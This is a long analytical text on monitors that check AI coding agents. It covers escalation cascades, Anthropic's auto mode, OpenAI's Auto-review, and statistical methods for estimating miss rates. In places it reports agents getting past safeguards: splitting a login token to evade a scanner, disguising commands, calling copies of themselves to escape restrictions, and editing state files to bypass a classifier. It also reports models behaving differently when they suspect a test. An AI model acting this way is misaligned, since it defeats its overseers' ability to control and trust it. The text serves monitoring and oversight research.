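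Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, tried to predict that benefit directly. Earlier cascades for this task ranked a batch of inputs by the probe's uncertainty and sent a fixed share of them to the stronger model, which Pona and colleagues call the expert. They object that a probe's confidence may not match whether it is right, and that its uncertainty doesn't indicate whether the expert would do any better.

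Their task was to recognize high-stakes conversations. In one case, the probe correctly gave a low score to a routine report on a wrist scan, but the uncertainty rule sent the report to the expert, which wrongly called it high-stakes. In another, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe confidently called this low-stakes, so the rule did not send it to the expert, which would have corrected the mistake.

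The method has four steps:

1. For each labelled example, calculate the benefit of escalating it: the probability that the expert gives to the correct label minus the probability that the probe gives to it. The benefit is negative if the expert would make the verdict worse.
2. Train a second probe to predict this benefit from the same activations. It is needed because the correct label is unknown when the system is in use.
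3. Take 100 possible thresholds for the predicted benefit and try them on a separate sample. Drop any threshold if another one performs at least as well with no more escalations.
4. On a further sample, test the remaining thresholds in order, starting with the one that escalates least. A threshold passes if so few escalations would be unlikely, with a probability of at most 10%, had the true rate been above the budget. Stop at the first failure, and use whichever of the passing thresholds performed best in step 3.

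Requiring statistical evidence in the last step leaves a safety margin. In the main experiments this sample had about 555 examples, so with a budget of 30%, a threshold would pass only if it escalated at most about 152 of them, or 27%. In use, the system compares each input with the fixed threshold as it arrives. It doesn't have to wait for a batch, which would delay an agent whose command is on hold until the monitor decides.

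Pona and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: conversations about online harm, clinical notes, doctor-patient dialogues, and exchanges where an assistant uses tools. Half of the examples were high-stakes. The probes read the activations of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and the expert was the much larger Gemma-3-27B. With a budget of 35%, the method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than escalating the most uncertain cases. It was also 4.0 points more likely to score a random high-stakes example above a random low-stakes one.

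The gains were larger when the expert was worse than the probe. In this test, the expert was Llama-3.2-1B itself, prompted to judge the conversations, and its verdicts were on average worse than the probe's on all four datasets. The second probe still identified some cases where the expert was better, and at the same 35% budget the method was 6.6 points more accurate than uncertainty-based escalation. When allowed to escalate up to 80% of cases, the method escalated only about 35%, while uncertainty-based escalation used the full 80%. But on the clinical notes, the cases it selected were worth escalating in only two of three training runs.

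The second probe's predictions were far from perfect. Their rank correlation with the actual benefit was 0.33 with the strong expert and 0.57 with the weak one. Part of the new method's advantage might have come from replacing the probe's score with the expert's, whereas the older method averaged the two. When Pona and colleagues applied the same rule to both methods, the new one still did better at low and moderate budgets.

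### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee in these experiments is that, with 90% confidence, the long-run share of escalated cases stays within the budget. Pona and colleagues checked it on 500 random splits of their data with a budget of 30%. The full method exceeded the budget in 3% of trials with the strong expert and 4% with the weak one, well below the permitted 10%. Testing a budget requires only counting escalations, so it needs no labels.

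The same procedure can guarantee a minimum accuracy instead, but this requires labelled examples. With a target of 80%, the method fell short in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% for a simpler approach that accepted any threshold reaching 80% on the calibration data. The greater reliability required escalating 45% of cases on average instead of 21%, and in a third of the trials the method could not certify any threshold.

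An accuracy guarantee is weak assurance for a safety monitor. If half the examples are high-stakes, a monitor can be 80% accurate and still miss 40% of the high-stakes ones. Accuracy is even less informative when defects are rare. The procedure could certify a maximum miss rate instead, but the sample would have to contain many known defects. To show with 90% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the cascade would have to catch all 230 known defects in a sample.

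As Zhang points out, statistical guarantees of this kind limit the rate of errors over a population of requests but do not certify any individual output. They also hold only if future traffic resembles the calibration sample. Pona and colleagues did not test the method on changed traffic, but their results for the separate datasets show how a change could affect escalation. With a budget of 20%, one calibrated threshold escalated 32% of the conversations about online harm and 8% of the tool-use exchanges. If the traffic shifted entirely to conversations like those about online harm, the system would exceed its budget by more than half.

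A developer would soon notice this, because escalations are easy to count. A fall in accuracy is harder to see, since the system may miss the new kind of defect without escalating more cases. Recalibrating on recent traffic would easily restore the budget guarantee, but restoring an accuracy guarantee would require new labels.

### Confident misses

A cascade cannot catch a defect that its first stage passes without escalating. Suppose the first stage flags 60% of defects, escalates 30% as doubtful, and passes the remaining 10% with high confidence. If the second stage misses a tenth of the defects it receives, the cascade misses 13% of all defects. A perfect second stage would lower this only to 10%. Cascades that escalate only flagged outputs miss more, because they also miss defects in the doubtful cases that the first stage passes.

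Escalating confident errors might not help much either, because the second stage often makes the same ones. Rao and Callison-Burch studied two cheap classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, that grade texts such as essays and chatbot replies against a list of criteria. Three language models that had graded the same items repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

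Some of these errors may not be real. Several people had graded 72 of Jev's confident errors, and they disagreed on 62 of them, so the grade treated as correct was open to doubt. Real or not, the errors clearly limited what cascades could gain. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, sending the less confident cases to a language model of a similarly inexpensive class gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. The cascades still saved money, matching the best language model on most of the datasets for less than half its cost.

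Pona and colleagues use a second probe to predict the benefit of escalation. This can catch some confident misses, including the question about damaging a car. But the second probe reads the same activations as the first, so the cascade will pass a defect if it leaves no trace there that either probe has learned to recognize.

Only checks that ignore the first stage's verdict can find the remaining confident misses. In the running example, the monitor passes about 9,877 of 10,000 actions, including 17 defects. Having a strong reviewer examine a random 1% of those actions, at $5 each, would cost nearly $500, and the sample would include a missed defect only about one time in six. Random review on this scale can reveal over time that confident misses exist, but it prevents almost none of them.

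## Monitors in use: what companies have reported

The best-documented cascade in everyday use is auto mode, which Anthropic added to Claude Code in March 2026. Earlier sections used its error rates as a running example. OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review, which does the same job for its coding agent, Codex. In both systems, a model approves or refuses the agent's requests in place of the user, but the systems differ in which actions the monitor checks and what information it receives.

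### How auto mode sorts an agent's actions

File reads and edits inside the project folder skip auto mode's classifier, as do searches and narrow commands the user has allowed in advance. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, access to files elsewhere on the machine and launching helper agents.

The classifier's quick first stage and its reasoning second stage use the same prompt except for the final instruction. At launch, this prompt listed more than twenty kinds of action to block and instructed the classifier to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user said otherwise. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the list also included merging a code change that no human had approved and printing a live credential into the transcript. Anthropic can therefore turn an action into a defect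 by editing the list, so a miss rate measured under the March rules may not hold under the September ones.

Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so hostile text in tool results can't reach them. It can still reach the agent, so a separate probe scans tool results and adds a warning when one looks like an attempt to hijack the agent.

The restriction causes a further problem when an agent delegates part of its job to a helper. In the helper's transcript, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the helper does looks authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the agent delegates the work, while the classifier can still see what the user asked for. It runs the classifier again on the helper's full transcript before the results go back to the first agent.

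### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary ones by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data out of the company. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

| | False alarms, ordinary actions | Misses, real overreaching actions | Misses, invented data leaks |
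|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the overreaching actions and about 4% of the invented leaks that reach it.

The classifier's usual mistake was misjudging the user's consent, which may explain why it caught more of the leaks. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. A user is less likely to say anything resembling permission to send secrets to a stranger. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

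The 0.4% corresponds to about 40 blocked actions. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked if any of those actions deserved blocking. If some did, the true false-alarm rate is lower. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so the Gusto figure alone can't show that the classifier stopped anything dangerous.

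Anthropic said in March that a 17% miss rate is a large improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably worse for people who review every action carefully. The August experiment with 1,053 testers, described earlier, suggests that few people review every action carefully.

### Improving the classifier by telling it more

In the summer of 2026, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context. The classifier's input now includes whether a repository is public or private. When a command could discard unsaved work, the input also includes which changes the user has not committed.

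Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted.

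The improvement suggests that cheap monitors in general benefit from seeing a few relevant facts, as long as those facts aren't mixed with the agent's own account or text that an attacker could have written. The original classifier did better without tool outputs than with them, but the later changes suggest that this doesn't mean a monitor should see as little as possible.

### Auto-review and the sandbox

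Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit within chosen folders and run local commands, but cannot access the network. Auto-review checks only requests to go beyond these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user. Without Auto-review, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

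The reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason only briefly. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it sees tool outputs and the agent's messages to the user, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that the reviewer can run its own read-only checks but rarely does. It can therefore find out where the agent got a job number, but it also reads text that might mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

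On synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, the reviewer denied 90.3% of the actions it should have denied. On synthetic attacks through hostile text, it denied 99.3% in three categories: running an attacker's code, leaking secrets and uploading data. With the remaining categories included, such as destructive deletions, the figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the drop to cases the reviewer rated as not serious enough to deny.

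A third result, 96.1% on a set of harmful sessions, comes from a more lenient test that counts one denial anywhere in a session as a detection. If its misses were independent, a reviewer that caught 28% of harmful actions would detect about 96% of sessions containing ten of them. Detection at the session level is adequate if the denial leads someone to stop the session, but less so if the first harmful action does the damage.

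### The 93% that nobody reviews

About 93% of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot never reached the reviewer. As with auto mode's exemptions, the overall catch rate depends on what share of the harmful actions were among them. If four fifths of harmful actions require leaving the sandbox, and so reach the reviewer, a reviewer that catches 90.3% of those catches 72% of all harmful actions. If only half do, it catches 45%.

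The share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer probably depends on the kind of harm. An agent without network access has to ask before it can send data out, so nearly all leaks should reach the reviewer. But the agent can delete the user's uncommitted work or write a security flaw into the project without leaving the sandbox. Exempting sandboxed actions from review is safest where the sandbox itself prevents the harm, which also makes a monitor unnecessary.

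Users can enlarge the gap through the permissions they give the agent. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, which lets the agent run almost anything. One person had permanently allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex with its protections switched off.

Auto mode has a similar gap but no sandbox to limit it. The 81% miss rate that an earlier section cited from besthub.dev comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. The gap was worst when the task was to clean up old build files, where 92.9% of unauthorized actions went through. The command-line tool for that job was often unavailable, so the agents instead edited the files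 that recorded the system's state, which let them bypass the classifier without having to try to evade it.

### Comparing the two systems

OpenAI measured Auto-review's 90.3% detection rate on invented cases, while Anthropic measured auto mode's 83% on real ones, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Auto mode detected 94.3% of the cases Anthropic invented, but those were all data leaks, while OpenAI's also included weakened security settings and irreversible operations.

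False alarm rates are also hard to compare, because which product looks better could depend on which actions are counted. Auto-review denied 0.9% of the requests that users had approved, but these denials made up less than 0.1% of all the agent's actions, because most actions never reached the reviewer. Auto mode's rate of 0.4% falls between these two figures, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 10,000 actions behind it included any that skip the classifier.

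In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tested auto mode and Auto-review against the same attacks. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models even without auto mode. The agents resisted nearly all the attacks themselves, so the test doesn't give a detection rate for auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded without Auto-review, which suggests that Auto-review stopped about 69% of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

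### Requests that don't state their limits

The newest comparison, from November 2026, uses the same 128 tasks as Ji and colleagues. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three products on those tasks and recorded the verdicts of each product's own monitor. The requests were deliberately vague about which jobs, services, files or branches the agent could touch.

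| Product | Monitor | Unauthorized actions missed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | Qwen 3.7 Max | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each monitor judged a different agent's actions, so the table isn't a ranking of the monitors. The numbers also vary between runs. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's monitor on the same 24 actions two more times, it missed 10 and then 16.

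The two error rates within each row can be compared, though, and they are bad. Codex's monitor blocked 7% of unauthorized actions and 10% of authorized ones. None of the three monitors blocked unauthorized actions significantly more often than authorized ones. Ji and colleagues' figures for the earlier version of auto mode are similar. Its classifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorized actions it saw and 31.9% of the authorized ones, so it did no better on these tasks than blocking at random.

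Missing information was the main reason, since 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, it could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't specify whose files it meant. A monitor could still have blocked the deletion because the request was vague, as Anthropic's instructions recommend. But the requests behind the authorized actions looked equally vague, so it would have blocked those too. In signal detection terms, *d′* was close to zero, so a stricter threshold would have reduced misses only by adding false alarms.

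Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, and had the monitors judge the same actions again. The miss rate fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 92% to between 20% and 26% for Codex, and from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code. The false alarm rate fell to 3% or less. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a user's own instructions often would not be.

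A stronger monitor made little difference when the limits were left unstated. Codex missed 77 of 84 unauthorized actions with Luna as the monitor and 82 with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because Opus refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. With Opus, false alarms on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

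Once the requests stated their limits, more context helped. An agent often cancels a job by its number, and a monitor can't tell from the number whose job it is. Nine models that judged such cancellations by the same procedure missed 60% of the unauthorized ones when they couldn't see tool outputs and 4% when they could. Anthropic accepted this loss of accuracy when it withheld tool outputs to protect the classifier from hostile text.

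Codex's remaining errors arose instead because its monitor can let low risk outweigh missing permission. The monitor rates how clearly the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. It approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized and of medium risk, usually on the grounds that they were small or reversible.

The added sentence helped the agents even more than the monitors. When the three agents restarted the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorized action in 384 runs. Stating the limits reduced both how often agents proposed unauthorized actions and how often monitors missed them, without requiring an additional model.

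### Reviewing code before people merge it

OpenAI also runs a monitor that comments on finished code and leaves the decision to the author. By October 2025 it was reviewing every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 external ones a day. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments.

In their 2025 post on the reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues explain that they deliberately accepted a lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. They want each comment's expected benefit to exceed its cost:

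P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0

Solving this for the probability that a comment is correct gives

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (saving + cost of a false alarm)

If checking took no time, this threshold would be the same as the one derived earlier for blocking an output. Suppose an uncaught bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The reviewer should then comment whenever the estimated chance that the bug is real is at least 21%. If each false alarm also makes the developer less likely to read the next comment, and that does as much harm as losing another hour, the threshold rises to about 58%.

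A bug gets fixed only if the reviewer reports it and the code's author acts on the report, so the two probabilities multiply. If a reviewer finds 60% of bugs and authors act on 90% of its correct comments, 54% of bugs get fixed. If it finds 80% but raises so many false alarms that authors act on only half of its correct comments, 40% get fixed. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms in order to catch more bugs in the checks they use while training models to write code, where no person has to read the false alarms.

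The 52.7% is only a rough measure of how often the comments are right. Code authors may make a trivial change that a comment suggests, or ignore a correct comment because they are in a hurry. It also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses, since a missed bug produces no comment. OpenAI found that 53% of comments on human-written code lead to a change, compared with 46% on code written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on its own model's code. But the 46% could be the same even if the reviewer were missing far more of the bugs in Codex's code.

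They also say merged code has needed fewer later bug fixes. This would be better evidence because it counts bugs that were missed, but they give no figures.

### Monitoring after the fact

A monitor that reads finished sessions doesn't keep the agent waiting, so it can be slower and more expensive. OpenAI uses one to check its employees' sessions with coding agents. When the company first described the monitor, it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model. It reads all of the agent's inputs, actions and reasoning, and covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The more serious cases go to people for review within 30 minutes. That is too late to prevent a database from being deleted, but the company can still withdraw a model that keeps attempting deletions.

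The monitor found agents that had disguised commands to get them past other monitors, called copies of themselves to escape restrictions and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI reported no sabotage or scheming, and said the monitor also flagged everything employees had reported on their own. This is somewhat reassuring, but employees mostly report what is easy to notice, so the monitor probably catches a larger share of those cases than of the rest.

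Reading whole sessions also catches harm that no single action reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole token. The formulas in earlier sections treat each output as good or defective by itself, so they don't cover cases like this one, where each step could look acceptable even though the sequence did not.

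After incidents like this one, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the session as it runs and can pause it until the user has looked at it. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it could run. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and the replays included only kinds of misbehaviour it already knew about.

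In a document on its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure includes only the actions that monitoring found, so it does not measure how reliable the monitor is. The true rate is higher if the monitor misses some of these actions.

### Did auto mode reduce serious harm?

Anthropic tried to measure whether users end up with less damage, which error rates on test sets can't show. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

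Among the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that the rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

Auto mode was opt-in during May and June, so users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Anthropic advised users to review actions themselves when changing important production systems, and those who followed that advice did their riskiest work in manual mode. An agent can do less damage in lower-risk work, such as a hobby project with no customer records to delete, even if its monitor is bad.

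The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose that serious harm occurred in 63 of every 10,000 sessions in both modes, and that the safety systems flagged all of those. If they also flagged enough harmless sessions to bring the total flagged to 1,000 in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Longer sessions could have the opposite effect, since auto mode lets the agent run for longer and so gives it more opportunities to do harm in each session.

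The grading may also favour auto mode. The classifier's typical mistake is to infer consent that the user never gave, and the grader had to make a very similar judgement. If the grader tends to make the same mistake, it will count some of the harm that the classifier let through as requested by the user, and leave it out of the 2.4%. No classifier had filtered the manual sessions in this way, so the same tendency would remove less harm from their total.

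The difference is large enough that auto mode may well have reduced harm, but these figures don't show by how much. Anthropic could make a better comparison because it introduced the new default in stages. Subscribers on its Pro, Max and Team plans began to get auto mode by default in August. Business customers on other plans had to wait for a later version, which starts terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic could compare how the rate of serious harm changed in the two groups between the two rollouts, counting all sessions regardless of which mode the user chose.

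## How well a monitor's miss rate can be known

A monitor's miss rate is much harder to measure than its false-alarm rate, although the outgoing defect rate depends mainly on misses. Users usually notice and complain when the monitor blocks a harmless command, but when it passes a harmful one, there may be no sign of a mistake until something breaks.

In the running example, a monitor with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate checks 10,000 actions, of which 100 are defective. It flags about 123 of them. A reviewer who reads all 123 will find about 40 harmless ones. Dividing 40 by 10,000 gives almost exactly the false-alarm rate, because nearly all of the actions are good. The 17 missed defects are among the 9,877 actions that the monitor passed, which nobody reads. Because the only defects on record are those the monitor caught, its detection rate appears to be 100%.

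Medical statisticians use the term *verification bias* for the error that arises when a test's own result determines which cases get a definitive check, as when only patients with a suspicious scan have a biopsy. Checking a sample of the passed items helps only if the calculation accounts for the fraction checked. Suppose a monitor catches 83 of 100 defects, and reviewers check every flagged action and a random 5% of the passed ones. They will find the 83 caught defects and, on average, less than one of the 17 missed defects. Without adjustment, these counts suggest a miss rate of about 1%. But each missed defect in the sample represents 20, and counting it 20 times gives an average of 17 missed defects, which corresponds to a miss rate of 17%.

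The bias can also mislead a developer who is tuning a monitor. When AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for models cheating in its tests, it revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It then estimated the miss rate from cheating that people had found by hand, and reported the monitor's counts as lower limits. A developer who skips that estimate may make a monitor worse without noticing. In the bell-curve example, raising the threshold to cut false alarms from 40 to 10 would increase missed defects from 17 to 30, but a developer who reviewed only the flags would see only the drop in false alarms.

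### Collecting real cases

The most natural test set consists of harmful actions that an agent has really attempted. Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 such actions, so the classifier presumably missed about nine. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, shows how uncertain this is. If *b* is the measured miss rate, *n* the number of known defects and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

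(*b* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*b*(1 − *b*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a monitor misses nine of 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Narrowing that to three percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 600 cases.

The published first-stage miss rate of 6.6% can't come from a single run on 52 actions, because three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Averaging would reduce the effect of randomness in the classifier's answers, but it would add no new actions, so much of the uncertainty would remain.

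The 52 cases are also not a random sample of harmful actions, because they include only actions that somebody noticed. If the classifier misses unnoticed harmful actions more often than noticed ones, its true miss rate is higher than the measured one.

Anthropic also used these cases to tune the classifier's first stage and to help decide which parts of the transcript to show. Choosing the best of several versions favours one that was lucky on the test. If five versions each had a true miss rate of 17%, and each faced a different set of 52 cases, the best would appear to miss only about 11% on average. The effect is smaller when all the versions face the same cases, as they did here. Apollo Research avoided this problem by keeping some attacks secret for its retest, but the 7% miss rate that Anthropic reported afterwards also includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier.

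### Planting defects

When real cases are too rare to estimate a miss rate well, researchers can test a monitor on invented ones. Trębacz and colleagues did this with Auto-review because OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented data leaks, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 7.3%. That interval applies only to invented leaks, and nobody knows how closely they resemble real ones.

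The way an experimenter creates the test cases can greatly change the measured miss rate. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, tested a monitor that OpenAI had once used in production. They kept the setting and tasks the same and changed only how they generated the harmful behaviour. When they used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, the miss rate varied from 0.5% to 20.8% depending on how far they had optimized the attacks. The best results of different methods ranged from 6.4% to 23.0%. In the running example, raising the miss rate from 0.5% to 20.8% would increase the number of defects released per 20,000 actions from one to about 42.

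Planted cases can also be too easy to detect. Griffin and colleagues found that some transcripts contained telltale signs, such as an agent reasoning about a "side task" that appeared nowhere in the instructions the monitor could see. An honest mistake would leave no such clue. The attacks could also be harder to detect than ordinary mistakes, because an agent that misunderstands a request isn't trying to hide anything. So a planted test doesn't reliably give even an upper or lower limit on the miss rate in use.

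The agent may also recognize that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but in Anthropic's own audit, a judge model found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema (2026) points out in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic says little about the size or direction of this effect.

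An agent that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested will give the monitor fewer harmful actions to judge, and these may differ from the harmful actions it takes in ordinary work. Inserting an attack into the record of a real session, as Apollo did, avoids this problem because the agent has already finished. But the monitor is also a language model, and it might become stricter if the inserted step looked staged. Researchers can avoid staged errors by letting an agent make its own mistakes, as Zhou and colleagues did, but this limits them to tasks for which someone can write an answer key.

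### Reviewing what the monitor passed

The most direct method is to have a strong reviewer examine a random sample of the actions that the monitor passed. These are real actions from current traffic, and the method doesn't depend on anyone having already noticed a problem. But very few passed actions are defective. At the example's outgoing defect rate of 0.17%, finding ten misses takes about 5,800 reviews, which would cost $29,000 at the earlier price of $5 each. If only 0.1% of the agent's actions were defective, finding ten misses would take ten times as many reviews.

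Even ten misses, combined with the defects the monitor is known to have caught, only narrow the miss rate to between about 9% and 27%. That range is hardly more precise than the one from the 52 collected cases. A smaller audit of 1,000 actions that this monitor passed has an 18% chance of finding no defects, and that result would still be compatible with a miss rate of 26%.

The reviewer also makes mistakes. If it wrongly marks one good action in 1,000 as defective, it will add about six good actions to the ten real misses, and the miss rate will appear to be about 24%. Having someone recheck those 16 actions easily corrects this. Defects that the reviewer overlooks are harder to correct for. Overlooking a random tenth of them would change the estimate very little, but a reviewer that tends to miss the same kinds of defects as the monitor could overlook most of the monitor's misses.

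A developer can find misses with fewer reviews by concentrating the audit on actions that looked suspicious. In Anthropic's classifier, the second stage reviews what the first stage flags and clears most of it. At a base rate of 1%, the published error rates imply that the second stage would clear about 812 of 10,000 actions, including ten of the 17 missed defects. Finding ten misses in this group would take about 780 reviews. The other seven or so would be among the roughly 9,065 actions that the first stage passed immediately. At that rate, finding ten would take nearly 14,000 reviews. Sampling the two groups at different rates and weighting the results would give an unbiased estimate of the overall miss rate, but measuring the first stage's own misses would still take many reviews.

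Searches of past records can miss incidents in the same way. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator.

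Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four again is reassuring, but a search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

### Comparing what two monitors catch

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then seeing how many of a second catch have marks. This method, called *capture-recapture*, also works for defects. If one inspector catches *n*₁ defects, another catches *n*₂, and both catch *m* of the same ones, the estimated total is

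*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

If the inspectors' errors are independent, the second catches the same share of the defects the first found as of all defects. The formula can therefore estimate how many defects both inspectors missed without a further search.

Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers can be used to check this formula, because each session contained exactly one dangerous command. The testers caught 143 commands and the classifier caught 937, including 137 that both caught. The formula estimates the total as 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978. The testers and the classifier together caught 943, so the estimate implies that about 35 went undetected, but the actual number was 110.

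The estimate is too low because the commands the testers caught were also easier for the classifier. It blocked 96% of those, but only 88% of the commands the testers approved. Someone who knew only about the commands the testers caught would put the classifier's miss rate at 4%, when it was really 11%. The correlation between the two sets of misses was only about 0.09, but that was enough to make the estimate leave out two thirds of the undetected commands. Chance alone doesn't explain the shortfall. The estimate depends heavily on the six commands that only a tester caught, but allowing for the uncertainty in that number gives a range of roughly 13 to 76 undetected commands, still well below 110.

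False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. Suppose two independent monitors with the running example's error rates each flag 123 of 10,000 actions. Both flag the same action in about 69 cases, so the formula gives about 219 defects when there are 100. A reviewer therefore has to confirm the flags before anyone applies the formula.

The method also works with more than two fallible inspectors. Derman, Lieberman and Ross (1983), in *Inspections with Unknown Detection Probabilities*, present it for a group of proofreaders who each read a whole manuscript. If there are *N* errors and reader *j* finds *n*ⱼ of them, that reader's detection rate is about *n*ⱼ/*N*, and the chance that every reader misses a given error is the product of the terms (1 − *n*ⱼ/*N*). If *T* is the number of different errors that the readers found between them, then

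*N* = *T* / [1 − Π(1 − *n*ⱼ/*N*)]

*N* appears on both sides, so one solves for it by repeated substitution, starting with *N* = *T* and putting each result back into the right-hand side until *N* stops changing. With two readers, this gives the same answer as the simpler formula.

That equation was already known, but Derman and colleagues extended it to cases where each reader reads only some of the chapters. In their simulations, four readers checked a manuscript with 70 errors in each of its four chapters. When every reader detected 90% of errors, the estimates were all 70 or 71. When the readers detected only 10% to 25%, the estimates ranged from 33 to 116. Their paper *On Sampling Inspection in the Presence of Inspection Errors* (1987) covers inspectors who examine samples from a large batch.

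They also proved that assuming all the readers are equally good, when they aren't, always raises the estimate. With the figures from Anthropic's study, that assumption would give an estimate of 2,128 dangerous commands, more than twice the true number.

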